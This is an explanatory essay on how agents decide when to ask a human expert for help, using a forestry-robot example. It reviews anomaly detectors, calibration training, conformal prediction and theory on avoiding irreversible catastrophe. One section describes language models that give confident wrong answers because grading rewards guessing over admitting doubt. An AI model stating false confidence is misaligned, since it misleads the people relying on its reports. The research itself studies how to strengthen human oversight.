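In their follow-up study, Mittag and colleagues propose a detector called ACTI that looks at transitions instead of single states. It is meant to solve a problem with prediction errors. A large error might mean that something is wrong, or only that the step was hard to predict, as when the robot bounces over roots. ACTI therefore uses a forward and a reverse network, which predict the next and the previous state like the two world models of Singh and colleagues. With *q* for the probability densities they give to what actually happened, the detector calculates

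$$i_t=\log q_f(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)-\log q_r(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t),\qquad z_t=\frac{|i_t-\mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}$$

where *f* stands for forward and *r* for reverse, and μ(*t*) and σ(*t*) are the average and spread of *i* at step *t* of normal episodes. The final signal is the average of *z* over the last 20 steps. If the roots lower both logarithms by 3, the difference between them doesn't change and the signal stays low. If a seized wheel lowers only the first by 3, the difference moves away from its normal value and the signal rises.

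The tests compared ACTI with 14 other detectors, three of them its own variants. They covered six simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and the game Breakout, with ten separately trained agents for each. ACTI had the highest average score, 0.958, compared with 0.917 for PEDM. Its lead over PEDM was larger for the weakest disturbances, at 0.923 to 0.827. ACTI also took 1.7 millionths of a second per step, while PEDM took 222.

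ACTI did not succeed for the reason that motivated its design. The researchers had planned, before seeing any results, to compare it with a version that used only the forward network but was otherwise the same, and the two scores were not significantly different. The forward-only version raised the alarm about two steps sooner and did better on a second measure of accuracy, so the researchers recommend it over the full ACTI. Most of the measured benefit came from averaging over 20 steps, which raised the score by 0.040 for disturbances of medium strength. Taking the action into account added 0.010, and comparing each step with what is normal at that point in an episode added 0.009.

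Without the forward-only version, readers would probably have credited the improvement to the reverse network. The planned comparison makes the study more convincing, even though the same researchers built the benchmark and the detector.

ACTI's 0.958 comes from the main comparison, which includes only disturbances that the researchers could apply at controlled strengths in all six tasks: noise, readings that drop to zero, sudden shifts and stuck controls. The best detector in the first study had scored above 0.9 on all of these, so the 0.958 doesn't mean that ACTI solves the hard cases in the table. On delayed readings, which the researchers could test in only two tasks, ACTI scored about 0.68. On changes that affect one action, it scored about 0.90 in Breakout, but no detector scored above 0.65 in Acrobot.

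False alarms would also be a problem on a hillside. The researchers set ACTI's threshold so that it flagged about 5% of normal steps, which would mean about 1,800 false flags an hour for a robot that makes 36,000 decisions an hour. The averaging would group many of these into longer alarms, but an operator would still soon learn to ignore them. A higher threshold would reduce the false alarms but delay the real ones.

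### Why language models guess

A robot whose policy is a language model can state its doubts directly, but these statements are useful only if they are accurate, which they are not always. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe asking DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

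They trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays. The model's uncertainty about these birthdays is epistemic, because a few more mentions would have reduced it.

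In the second stage, developers refine the model and judge their progress by its results on standard tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". Suppose the robot has reached the stand and thinks there is a 20% chance that the trees are larches. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, "larch" has an expected score of 0.2 and "I don't know" scores 0. Because a guess never scores lower than "I don't know", a model that guesses whenever it is unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its doubts. The nine tests include SWE-bench, in which a model has to repair software. A model that reports it can't find the fault gets no more credit than one that submits a bad repair.

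Their proposal is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. For a chosen confidence threshold *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points and "I don't know" still scores 0. If the probability of being right is *p*, answering is worthwhile when

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\qquad\text{that is, when } p>t$$

The penalty is 1 when *t* = 0.5, 3 when *t* = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula), and 9 when *t* = 0.9. At *t* = 0.75, "larch" would have an expected score of 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, so the robot should say it doesn't know.

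The argument about incentives is sound, and Kalai and colleagues call their proof trivial. But their survey of tests can't show how much of the guessing in current models comes from the grading. Measuring that would require changing the reward and retraining a model.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ran such an experiment. Their model gives an answer *y* and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The usual reward for training models to reason is 1 if the answer matches the correct one, *y*\*, and 0 otherwise. They subtract a penalty, known as the Brier score, for the gap between the stated confidence and the result:

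$$R(y,q,y^*)=\mathbb{1}_{y\equiv y^*}-\bigl(q-\mathbb{1}_{y\equiv y^*}\bigr)^2$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. If the model states 100% confidence, its reward is 1 when it is right and −1 when it is wrong, which averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it states 60%, the average is 0.36, the highest average possible. In general, the best stated confidence is the true probability *p*, and the average reward is then *p*².

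Since *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. This is not true of every penalty that encourages accurate confidence. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that gave an answer with a 50% chance of being right and stated its confidence as 50% would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could score 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

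The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two passages. For two thirds of the questions, they removed one or both passages, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They measured calibration error by grouping answers with similar stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The last two columns show averages over six other sets of questions.

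| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other questions | Calibration error on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with confidence penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The figures for the right-or-wrong reward match those of a model that always states 100% confidence. Such a model's calibration error equals its share of wrong answers, which is 0.37 for the training task and 0.46 for the other questions. Its confidence also could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the measured ability to do so was 0.50, the same as guessing. The confidence penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

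Asking a model to think about its uncertainty improved its calibration much less than changing its reward did. When Damani and colleagues told the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.09 even when they told it to skip the analysis.

The improvement was much weaker on unfamiliar questions, where the calibration error was still 0.21. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. If the manufacturer trained the robot this way on dry slopes, its stated confidence might be very accurate there but much too high on wet clay. After weeks of dry weather, operators would have reason to trust the number, even though it could become unreliable as soon as the ground got wet.

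Damani and colleagues tested single answers to questions, but a trip through the forest depends on many decisions in a row. If the robot is correctly 90% confident at each of ten forks, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of getting all ten right is only about 35%. An accurate estimate at one fork therefore doesn't establish that the robot can judge its chances for the whole route. To test that, the manufacturer would have to record the robot's predicted chance of arriving before it leaves the depot on each trip, then compare those predictions with how often it arrives.

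## Deciding when to ask an expert

At the fork, the ensemble's five estimates show that the steep track's value is uncertain. Whether the robot should call the forester also depends on how much her answer could improve the trip and on the drawbacks of calling her. The robot uses the request rule to decide whether to call at each step. In practice, engineers use simple rules, such as a threshold on an uncertainty signal, but calculating an answer's value directly shows what those rules leave out.

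### The value of asking

Treat the robot's five value networks as five equally likely descriptions of the fork, and assume that the forester knows which one is right.

| If this network is right | Steep track | Flat track | Value of the better track |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 8 | 5.0 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 10 | 5.1 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Average | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.34 |

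Without her, the robot takes the steep track whichever network is right and gets 6.0 on average. With her, it gets 7.34. Asking is therefore worth 1.34, and it pays if the query cost is lower than that. In three of the five cases she only confirms the robot's choice. The whole gain comes from the other two, where she sends it along the flat track and saves it 2.9 and 3.8. Decision theorists call this quantity the expected value of perfect information. For *n* networks it is

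$$V_{\text{ask}}(s)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_a Q_i(s,a)-\max_a\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}Q_i(s,a)$$

The query cost has to be on the same scale as the rewards. In the reward table for the fork, the steep track's 18-minute advantage was worth 3.5, or about 0.19 a minute. At that rate, and ignoring the forester's time, the robot could wait almost 7 minutes for an answer before the delay outweighed the benefit of calling.

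Experts also make mistakes. If the forester picks the better track 80% of the time and the robot always follows her, it gets 0.8 × 7.34 + 0.2 × 3.66 = 6.60, where 3.66 is the average value of the worse track. Her advice is then worth 0.60. If she is right less than about 64% of the time, the robot does better on its own, even with no penalty for asking.

The signals that engineers use can rank situations quite differently, as a comparison of the fork with two other places shows. At the bog, both tracks later cross the same wet meadow, so the networks disagree about both by the same amount. Their estimates are 9, 8, 2, 10 and 1 for one track, and 8, 7, 1, 9 and 0 for the other. At the level junction, the tracks are worth about 8.0 and 7.9, and the networks nearly agree.

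| | Fork | Bog | Level junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of asking | 1.34 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Variance across networks, averaged over the tracks | 7.01 | 14 | 0.01 |
| Entropy of the action probabilities | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Gap between the tracks' average values | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

A rule based on variance would call the forester first at the bog. Every network prefers the same track there, so her choice between the two could change nothing, though she could still help by suggesting something the robot hadn't considered, such as turning back. A rule based on entropy would call her first at the junction, where either track will do. The gap between the values is the same at the fork and the bog.

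The value of asking is calculated from the agent's own estimates, so it can be wrong when they are. If all five networks rate the steep track at 9 and the flat one at 5, the value of asking is 0. But if the wet clay means the steep track is actually worth only 2, her answer would have been worth 3. The calculation also covers one decision at a time, so it leaves out the option of driving on and asking later.

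### Thresholds and the expert's workload

Under the simplest request rule, the agent asks for help when an uncertainty signal exceeds a fixed threshold. A natural starting point for choosing the threshold is the number of questions the expert can handle. Suppose the forester can answer 20 an hour. The robot makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so the signal should exceed the threshold for about 0.06% of them. The designer can find that threshold by recording the signal in training and picking the level it exceeds that often.

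That calculation holds only while the forest resembles the training data. If rain pushes the signal over the threshold in 1% of decisions, the forester gets 360 requests an hour. The requests would also come in bursts, because the agent makes 30 decisions in a row during three seconds of uncertainty at one fork. A practical rule therefore has to specify when the expert's help begins and how long it lasts.

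### Spending a limited budget

When the expert can give only a fixed amount of advice, the rule also has to save some of it for later. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, studied this with a trained agent as the teacher and a beginner as the student. The teacher watched every step and could tell the student what to do a fixed number of times. In Pac-Man the budget was 1,000 pieces of advice, about half the steps in one well-played game. In Mountain Car it was 100. They compared four ways of spending it:

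- Early advising gives the advice in the first states the student meets.
- Importance advising saves it for states where the gap between the teacher's highest and lowest action values exceeds a threshold.
- Mistake correcting has the student announce its next action, and the teacher speaks up only if the state is important and the action is wrong.
- Predictive advising does the same without the announcement. The teacher trains a classifier to guess what the student is about to do.

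In Pac-Man, importance advising was slightly better than early advising in most pairings of teacher and student, though in two of them the difference was not significant. The comparison somewhat favors importance advising, because Torrey and Taylor tried ten thresholds for each pairing and reported the best. With a threshold of 0, importance advising becomes early advising, so the best threshold was unlikely to do worse.

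Mistake correcting did better than importance advising in Pac-Man, with both methods' thresholds tuned in the same way. A student that already knows the right move in an important state gains nothing from being told it. Predictive advising came closer to mistake correcting when its classifier guessed more accurately. It matched mistake correcting in one pairing, where the classifier was right 79% of the time, and fell slightly below importance advising in another, where the classifier was right only 61% of the time.

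The teachers did not have to be better than their students. Some students learned faster with help from teachers that had a less informative description of the game, and then outperformed those teachers.

The arrow on the robot's display provides the announcement that mistake correcting needs. A forester who sees it pointing up a wet slope can overrule the robot, and she gives no advice at forks where the robot is already right. But she has to watch the display all the time, and people with other work to do miss failures. In *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training*, Amir, Kamar and colleagues (2016) aimed to reduce this burden by having the student and teacher jointly initiate advice, and tested the idea in Pac-Man. The robot could similarly signal when a fork may need the forester's attention, and she would then decide whether to step in.

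### Asking when the value estimates disagree

RCMP, the method that measures disagreement among the heads of one network, leaves the decision to the student. Da Silva and colleagues designed it for agents that are still learning. At every step the agent does the following:

1. It observes the state and calculates the variance across its heads.
2. If the variance is above the threshold and the expert is available, it takes the action the expert suggests.
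3. Otherwise it acts on its own, including the usual random exploration.
4. It updates its network from the result, whoever chose the action.

The agent treats the expert's advice as an action worth trying and learns from the reward that follows, so bad advice can lose its influence over time and the agent can end up better than the expert. The check on whether the expert is available can represent a budget or a practical limit, such as the forester being out of radio range.

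The first test was a small grid with a goal worth +1 and holes worth −1. Next to a hole, the agent had a 25% chance of falling in whatever it did. The expert followed the best possible policy and could advise for up to 700 steps. Once the variance passed the threshold, the expert stayed in control until the end of the episode. RCMP stopped asking after about 200 learning steps and left part of its advice budget unused, while random advice and importance advising used all 700 steps. RCMP learned faster than an agent with random advice or none, and as fast as one with importance advising.

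In the Atari game Pong, the expert was a trained agent that was not guaranteed to play perfectly. RCMP again used less advice, and this time scored higher than all the alternatives, though it took about a million steps to pull ahead of an agent without advice. The paper's summary says RCMP beats importance advising in both tasks, but only the Pong result supports this. The evidence from Pong is also weaker, with 20 repetitions compared with 200 for the grid, and 60% confidence intervals, which are less than half as wide as the usual 95% ones.

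RCMP has a clear practical advantage even where it performs no better than importance advising, because its expert only has to answer when asked, which a forester can do. Importance advising requires an expert that has action values and watches every step.

RCMP's decline in requests would not carry over to a robot with a frozen policy. The RCMP agent asked less and less because each answer helped it learn, which brought its heads' estimates closer together. A frozen robot that calls the forester at a fork on Monday will have the same five estimates there on Tuesday and will call her again.

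### Asking when the outcome is uncertain

In Singi and colleagues' method, the agent learns the variance of its return during training, without consulting an expert. Once deployed, it lets the expert choose the next action whenever the variance reaches a threshold. A designer can change how often the agent asks for help by raising or lowering the threshold, without retraining the agent.

They compared this with an agent that learned when to ask by trial and error. For that agent, calling the expert was one more action it could take, and each call cost it a penalty during training. Without the penalty it would always have called, since the expert was perfect. The comparison covered the three grid worlds described earlier:

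| Grid world | Result |
|---|---|
| Traps | The two agents did about equally well for the same number of calls |
| Risky shortcut | The agent trained with the expert earned more |
| Limited view | The variance rule earned more when it could make between about 2 and 8 calls, and the two were about equal with more |

A threshold added after training can't teach an agent to plan around the expert's help, which is why that agent lost in the shortcut world. It had learned to act alone, so it took the long way round and avoided most of the states in which it would have asked. The agent trained with the expert had learned to rely on help, so it headed for the narrow passage and asked when it got there. In the forest, a robot trained with the expert would climb to the edge of the wet clay and then call the forester, while one trained alone would take the flat track. Climbing is the better plan if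 the forester answers, but the worse one if the hillside has no signal.

Learning to ask by trial and error took about 70,000 calls to the expert for each agent trained in the two fully visible worlds. At ten seconds a call, a forester would need more than 190 hours to answer them. The method was also hard to control. In the shortcut world, Singi and colleagues could not find a penalty that made an agent finish the task with just two calls.

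These grids are small, and the expert never makes a mistake. The results support using the variance rule, which takes little computation, to decide when to make a few calls to the expert. They don't show how well the rule would work with a forester who is sometimes wrong, or on terrain unlike any in training.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

The manufacturer can't tell from any of these rules how often the robot will go wrong at a given threshold. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) presents KnowNo, a method that makes this possible under certain conditions for robots that plan with a language model. In one example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal.

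KnowNo uses a statistical technique called conformal prediction. It works as follows:

1. The language model proposes several possible next actions and labels them with letters. The probability it gives each letter serves as its confidence in that action.
2. Before deployment, engineers collect *N* example situations and mark the right action in each. This is the calibration set. Each example gets a score, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right action, so a high score means the model did badly.
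3. The engineers choose an acceptable error rate ε, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and take the one at position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − ε)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score *q̂*.
4. In a new situation, the robot keeps every action whose probability is at least 1 − *q̂*. If exactly one action is left, the robot takes it. Otherwise it asks for help.

With 400 example forks and an error rate of 10%, the position is 401 × 0.9 = 360.9, rounded up to 361. If the 361st score is 0.75, the robot keeps every action with a probability of at least 25%. At the fork, the steep track has 73%, the flat one 27% and waiting 0.2%, so two actions remain and the robot calls the forester. If the 361st score were 0.70, the cutoff would be 30%, so only the steep track would remain and the robot would climb without asking. The calibration set thus determines the threshold, which somebody would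 otherwise have to guess.

With *C(x)* for the actions kept in situation *x* and *y* for the right one, the guarantee is

$$\Pr\bigl(y\in C(x)\bigr)\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

If the new fork comes from the same source as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 401 positions in the combined ranking. The chance that it falls in the lowest 361 is 361/401, or just over 90%, and in those cases the robot keeps the right action. If the forester picks correctly whenever the robot asks her, the robot acts correctly at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate, but if the confidence is useless, the robot asks nearly every time.

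The 90% is an average over forks. If nine forks in ten are dry, a robot that keeps the right action at 99% of the dry forks and 9% of the wet ones still averages 90%. The figure also applies to single decisions rather than whole trips, so for tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, scoring each by the step where the model gave the right action the lowest probability. The method counts every error equally, so the robot would call the forester at the level junction, where the two tracks have probabilities of 52% and 48%, just as it would at a cliff.

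Distribution shift breaks the guarantee because a new fork is no longer equally likely to fall at any position in the ranking. Suppose all 400 examples came from dry tracks. On wet clay, the right action is to take the flat track, but the model gives it 10% and the steep track 90%. Only the steep track clears the 25% threshold, so the robot climbs without asking. The procedure gives no warning, and the manufacturer's certificate still lists the 90% guarantee.

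Engineers can correct for a shift they know about, such as wet ground, by collecting a separate calibration set for it. The formula requires at least 9 examples for an error rate of 10% and 99 for an error rate of 1%. With so few examples, the threshold is the highest score in the set, so the robot will probably ask for help very often. Engineers can't collect a calibration set for a shift that nobody has foreseen.

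### Training language models to ask

A robot controlled by a language model can also learn to ask through its reward. Suppose a right choice earns 1, a wrong choice earns 0, and asking an always-correct expert earns 1 minus a query cost *c*. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its best policy is to ask when

$$p<1-c$$

If asking an expert carries a penalty of 0.3, the model should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 70%. If the reward instead counts only answers the model reaches alone, asking scores 0 and the model learns never to ask. Kalai and colleagues found the same problem in standard tests, which give no credit for "I don't know".

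In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Ramrakhya and colleagues trained a simulated household robot to fetch a particular object after an ambiguous instruction. The robot can ask questions to find out which object the person means. A language model generated the rewards, so the researchers did not need large numbers of human demonstrations. The trained robot did better than GPT-4o, which had no training on the task.

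Using software in place of people lets an agent ask tens of thousands of practice questions. But the agent then learns when the software's answers are useful, and a forester may answer more slowly or vaguely, or be busy. The household robot's uncertainty was also easier to detect, because the instruction was ambiguous and the need to ask was visible in the text and images. A robot on wet clay may have a clear instruction but a wrong belief about the ground. Rewarding it for asking only helps there if its training included cases in which that belief was wrong.

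### Asking an expert the agent has never met

A manufacturer usually has to set the request rule before the robot has worked with the forester or seen her forest. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem YRC-0, where YRC stands for "yield and request control", and provides a benchmark for it. The detailed results below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), published in February 2025.

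In the benchmark, an agent and an expert share one body, such as a game character or a robot arm. The agent is good at the training tasks, but deployment involves different tasks that the expert is good at. At each step, a request rule decides which of them acts, so the agent can take back control after the expert takes over. The rule can use the agent's observations and the internal activity of its network, but gets no information about how the expert chooses actions. During training, the rule has no access to the expert or the deployment tasks.

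Each step on which the expert acts has a cost:

$$r_t=R(s_t,a_t)-\alpha\,\bar R\;\mathbb{1}_{\text{expert acts}},\qquad \bar R=\frac{\bar G}{\bar L}$$

*Ḡ* is the expert's average return when it works alone on the deployment tasks, and *L̄* is its average number of steps. α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the penalty for help, and 𝟙 is 1 when the expert acts and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the forester, driving by remote control, earns 10 over 200 steps, or 0.05 a step. With α = 0.4, each step she drives subtracts 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 from the score. If she drives the whole way, the score is 10 − 4 = 6. If the robot asks her to drive for only 50 steps and earns 9, the score is 9 − 1 = 8. With α = 1, the score is about 0 if she drives the whole way. Since users will value an expert's time differently, Danesh and colleagues test each rule at several values of α and score it by the area under the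 resulting curve.

#### Rehearsing with a weakened agent

Many request rules have a setting, such as a threshold, that somebody has to choose without seeing the deployment tasks. Danesh and colleagues choose it in a rehearsal where everyone plays a different part:

| Part | At deployment | In the rehearsal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that may need help | The robot | A weaker robot, trained on far fewer tracks |
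| Expert | The forester | The robot |
| Tasks | The new forest | The training tracks |

The weaker robot struggles on the training tracks, much as the real robot is likely to struggle in the new forest. The real robot is competent enough on the training tracks to act as the weaker robot's expert. Engineers test a range of thresholds in this rehearsal and deploy the best one.

The rehearsal is useful only if the weaker robot is weak to the right degree. The researchers required the weaker agent's average return on the training tasks to be no more than half the real agent's, and no more than five times the real agent's average return on the deployment tasks. To check the second condition, the manufacturer would have to estimate how badly the real robot will do in the new forest, using at least a few trial runs there or a good guess. The researchers left out environments in which they couldn't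 meet these conditions, and found that the rehearsal worked poorly in many of them, so the published results probably overstate how well it works.

#### Results in 19 environments

The remaining 19 environments are 3 grid worlds, 11 video games and 5 tasks for a simulated robot arm that follows spoken-style instructions. The deployment tasks had, for example, larger mazes, harder levels or blocks of different colors. Trained agents acted as the experts in the grid worlds and games, and a hand-written program acted as the expert for the arm. The researchers compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 rules for requesting help.

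No method had the highest score in more than 3 of the 19 environments. That count somewhat exaggerates how inconsistent the results are, because several of the methods are similar and can split the wins between them. Five, for example, put a threshold on some summary of the agent's action scores. Still, a manufacturer could not confidently pick any of the methods for a new forest.

Methods tuned in the rehearsal performed best in 14 environments. One of them called the expert at random, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal, and it beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Trinh and colleagues had found the same in CoinRun. Manufacturers can therefore easily check whether an uncertainty signal contributes anything by comparing it with random requests that use the same amount of expert help.

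The benchmark may also favor random asking because it penalizes fifty single steps of help scattered over a trip exactly as much as one stretch of fifty. For a forester, fifty interruptions would be far worse than one, and she would need time to work out where the robot was before each answer. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that real costs can vary with the context and over time. If the benchmark also penalized each interruption, random asking would probably do worse against rules that call the expert once and keep getting help over many steps.

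The researchers replaced one part of the methods at a time with an ideal version to find out what limited their performance. Choosing the settings with full knowledge of the deployment tasks, instead of in the rehearsal, made little difference except in CoinRun and Bossfight, another of the games. Replacing the simple thresholds with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning made a large difference in 10 of the 19 environments.

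They conclude that thresholds are too simple a rule. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of simplicity. The neural network was trained on the deployment tasks with the expert present, so it had information that no method could have in the real problem. Some of its advantage could come from that information rather than from its more flexible form. Training an equally flexible network in the rehearsal, without access to the deployment tasks, would separate the two effects.

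Comparing the same privileged networks also showed which inputs are useful for deciding when to ask. Some networks received what the agent saw, such as the game's images, and others received only the agent's internal features or its action probabilities. In 15 of the 19 environments, networks whose inputs included the raw observations did better than those given only the agent's internal information. Training an agent only to do its task apparently doesn't give it usable internal information about what it hasn't learned. This is consistent with the example of the CoinRun agent, whose features seemed to contain no information about the coin.

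The finding about inputs suggests that the forestry robot's request rule should use the camera image itself rather than the policy network's representation of it. But a rule that learns from images needs examples of places where help made a difference. The networks in the experiment were trained on examples from the deployment tasks, while a new robot has none from the forest where it will work.

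## Asking for help when mistakes cannot be undone

The rules described so far for requesting help treat a mistake as a loss of reward that later successes can make up for, but a robot that rolls into a ravine can't continue its task. Several theorists have therefore studied whether an agent can learn a task while asking an expert only a limited number of questions and keeping its total chance of disaster close to zero. They have proved that it can under certain conditions, which a forest would only partly meet.

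### Why the usual guarantees need recoverable mistakes

Theorists usually judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is the reward a reference policy would have earned minus the reward the agent earned. They typically prove that regret per step approaches zero as the number of steps *T* grows. The algorithms in these proofs essentially try every kind of behavior and keep what works. If a robot loses 1,000 points in early experiments, the loss averages 1 point per step over 1,000 steps but only 0.001 over a million.

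This reasoning fails if one experiment can permanently disable the robot. Theorists usually rule that out by assuming that any action can do only limited harm, that the agent returns to the start after each attempt, or that it can get from any state to any other. These assumptions can all hold in a simulator, but they can't all hold for a robot on a hillside.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents without such protection that are guaranteed to approach the best possible performance in every environment a computer could simulate. They prove that, unless the true environment offers near-maximal reward forever, any event will either happen to such an agent or become permanently out of its reach. A robot, for example, will either destroy itself or end up unable to, perhaps because it is stuck in a ditch.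 This happens because the agent has to keep testing every option.

A wrecked robot can satisfy the theorem's definition of optimal performance, which compares the agent with the best policy from its current position. At the bottom of a ravine, no policy earns any reward, so the robot is doing as well as possible. The theorem doesn't apply to a robot that isn't guaranteed to perform optimally in every possible environment, but it does show that such a guarantee is dangerous.

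### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, define a catastrophe as any irreparable error and make avoiding it the agent's only goal. At each step *t*, the agent receives an input *x* and either picks an action *y* or asks an expert, whom they call the mentor. The mentor shows the agent what she would do. The payoff μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all *T* steps is therefore the product of the payoffs, and regret is the gap between the mentor's chance and the agent's:

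$$R_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\bigl(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\bigr)-\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

where π with the index *m* is the mentor's policy.

Multiplying an agent's payoffs, rather than adding them, shows how small risks build up when the agent takes them repeatedly. If each of 100 steps is 99% safe, the payoffs add up to 99 out of a possible 100, but their product is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the agent probably won't get through all 100 steps. A robot that makes 36,000 decisions an hour, each with a 1 in 10,000 risk, would have less than a 3% chance of lasting the hour.

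For the same reason, Plaut and colleagues require the total regret, not just the regret per step, to approach zero as the planned job gets longer. Suppose a designer gets the risk of disaster per step down to 1% for a job of 10,000 steps and to 0.1% for a job of a million. The risk per step is lower in the longer job, but the risks add up to 1,000 instead of 100, so disaster is even closer to certain. Total regret can't fall during a job, so the designer has to choose stricter settings from the start for a longer one.

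The agent also never observes its payoffs. A robot that reaches the top of a slope doesn't find out whether its chance of tipping over was 1% or 30%. In this model, the agent learns only from the mentor's answers.

### No guarantee in general

They show that, in the worst case, any algorithm either keeps asking for help at a steady rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a mentor who never causes one. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of time steps, *T*, the worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible value.

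The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly risky. Knowing which action is safe in one section does not help predict which is safe in the next. The risk is highest in the middle of a section and falls to zero at its edges, so the payoffs change gradually.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 patches of ground, each with a firm side and a soft side. The robot crosses patches at random for a million steps and can ask the forester about up to 1,000 of them. On the other 9,000 or more, it has to guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time. If each wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the risks from some 450,000 wrong guesses sum to about 11. The robot then has around a 1 in 77,000 chance of getting through, while the forester would have crossed every patch safely.

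The proof only works with more patches than the robot can ask about, but fewer than the number of steps. With as many patches as steps, each patch is so small that the gradual change in risk keeps every mistake very mild, and the total risk stops growing.

The theorem shows that nobody can guarantee safety with few questions unless they know something about the mentor's choices that lets an answer in one place help in another. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict what will happen on real terrain, which isn't designed to make a robot fail.

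### When a few answers are enough

Plaut and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the agent's total regret and the share of steps on which it asks for help both approach zero as *T* grows.

One condition is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Whether an agent could learn the class depends on how flexible it is. Suppose the forester climbs whenever the slope is below some limit, and the robot only has to learn the limit. Each answer then rules out many possibilities, because a forester who climbs one slope would also climb any gentler one, and a forester who avoids it would also avoid any steeper one. The class in the patches example has no such pattern, since any combination of firm and soft sides is possible. For the slope rule, the theorem also requires that the inputs not be too concentrated on a few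 precise values, because an opponent who could pick each slope exactly could keep testing the robot at the edge of what it had learned.

The other condition, local generalization, is that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$\bigl|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\bigr|\le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

The left side is how much safety at *x* changes when the agent uses the mentor's answer for *x′* instead of her answer for *x*. The right side is the distance between the two situations times a constant *L*. If *L* is 0.002 per degree of slope, using the answer from a fork whose slope differs by 2 degrees lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.004.

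Neither condition is enough alone. The robot fails even though the patches satisfy local generalization. Without local generalization, even a learnable policy isn't safe to learn, because an action that was fine in one place could be fatal right next to it.

The algorithm keeps a set of candidate policies, each with a weight. At each step, it does the following:

1. It picks a candidate at random, favoring those with higher weights, and notes the action that candidate proposes.
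2. With a small probability, it asks the mentor anyway and lowers the weights of candidates that disagree with her answer.
3. It finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor, when asked, chose the proposed action.
4. If that situation is close enough, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks, does what she says and stores the answer.

The search covers only answers that match the proposed action. Suppose the robot compares forks by slope alone, with a limit of 1 degree. The forester has chosen the steep track at 12 degrees and the flat one at 15. At 12.5 degrees, the robot can climb without asking. If it proposes to climb at 14.5 degrees, it has to ask, because the only answer within 1 degree was to take the flat track.

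This adds a rule for setting the threshold and a proof to the familiar idea of a novelty detector that triggers a request for help.

### Why the total risk shrinks

The proof bounds the number of mistakes and the damage from each one separately. A mistake here is any step on which the robot acts alone and does something the forester wouldn't have done. Random checks limit the number of mistakes. If the robot checks one step in 100, it will make about 100 mistakes for each one that a check catches, and with a learnable class it needs only a limited number of caught mistakes to find a good policy.

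The distance test limits the damage. If the robot climbs at 12.5 degrees where the forester would have taken the flat track, it is still copying what she did at 12 degrees. Local generalization then caps the extra risk at half a degree times *L*. With ε for the distance limit and *M* for the expected number of mistakes, the total extra risk is at most

$$L\,\varepsilon\,M$$

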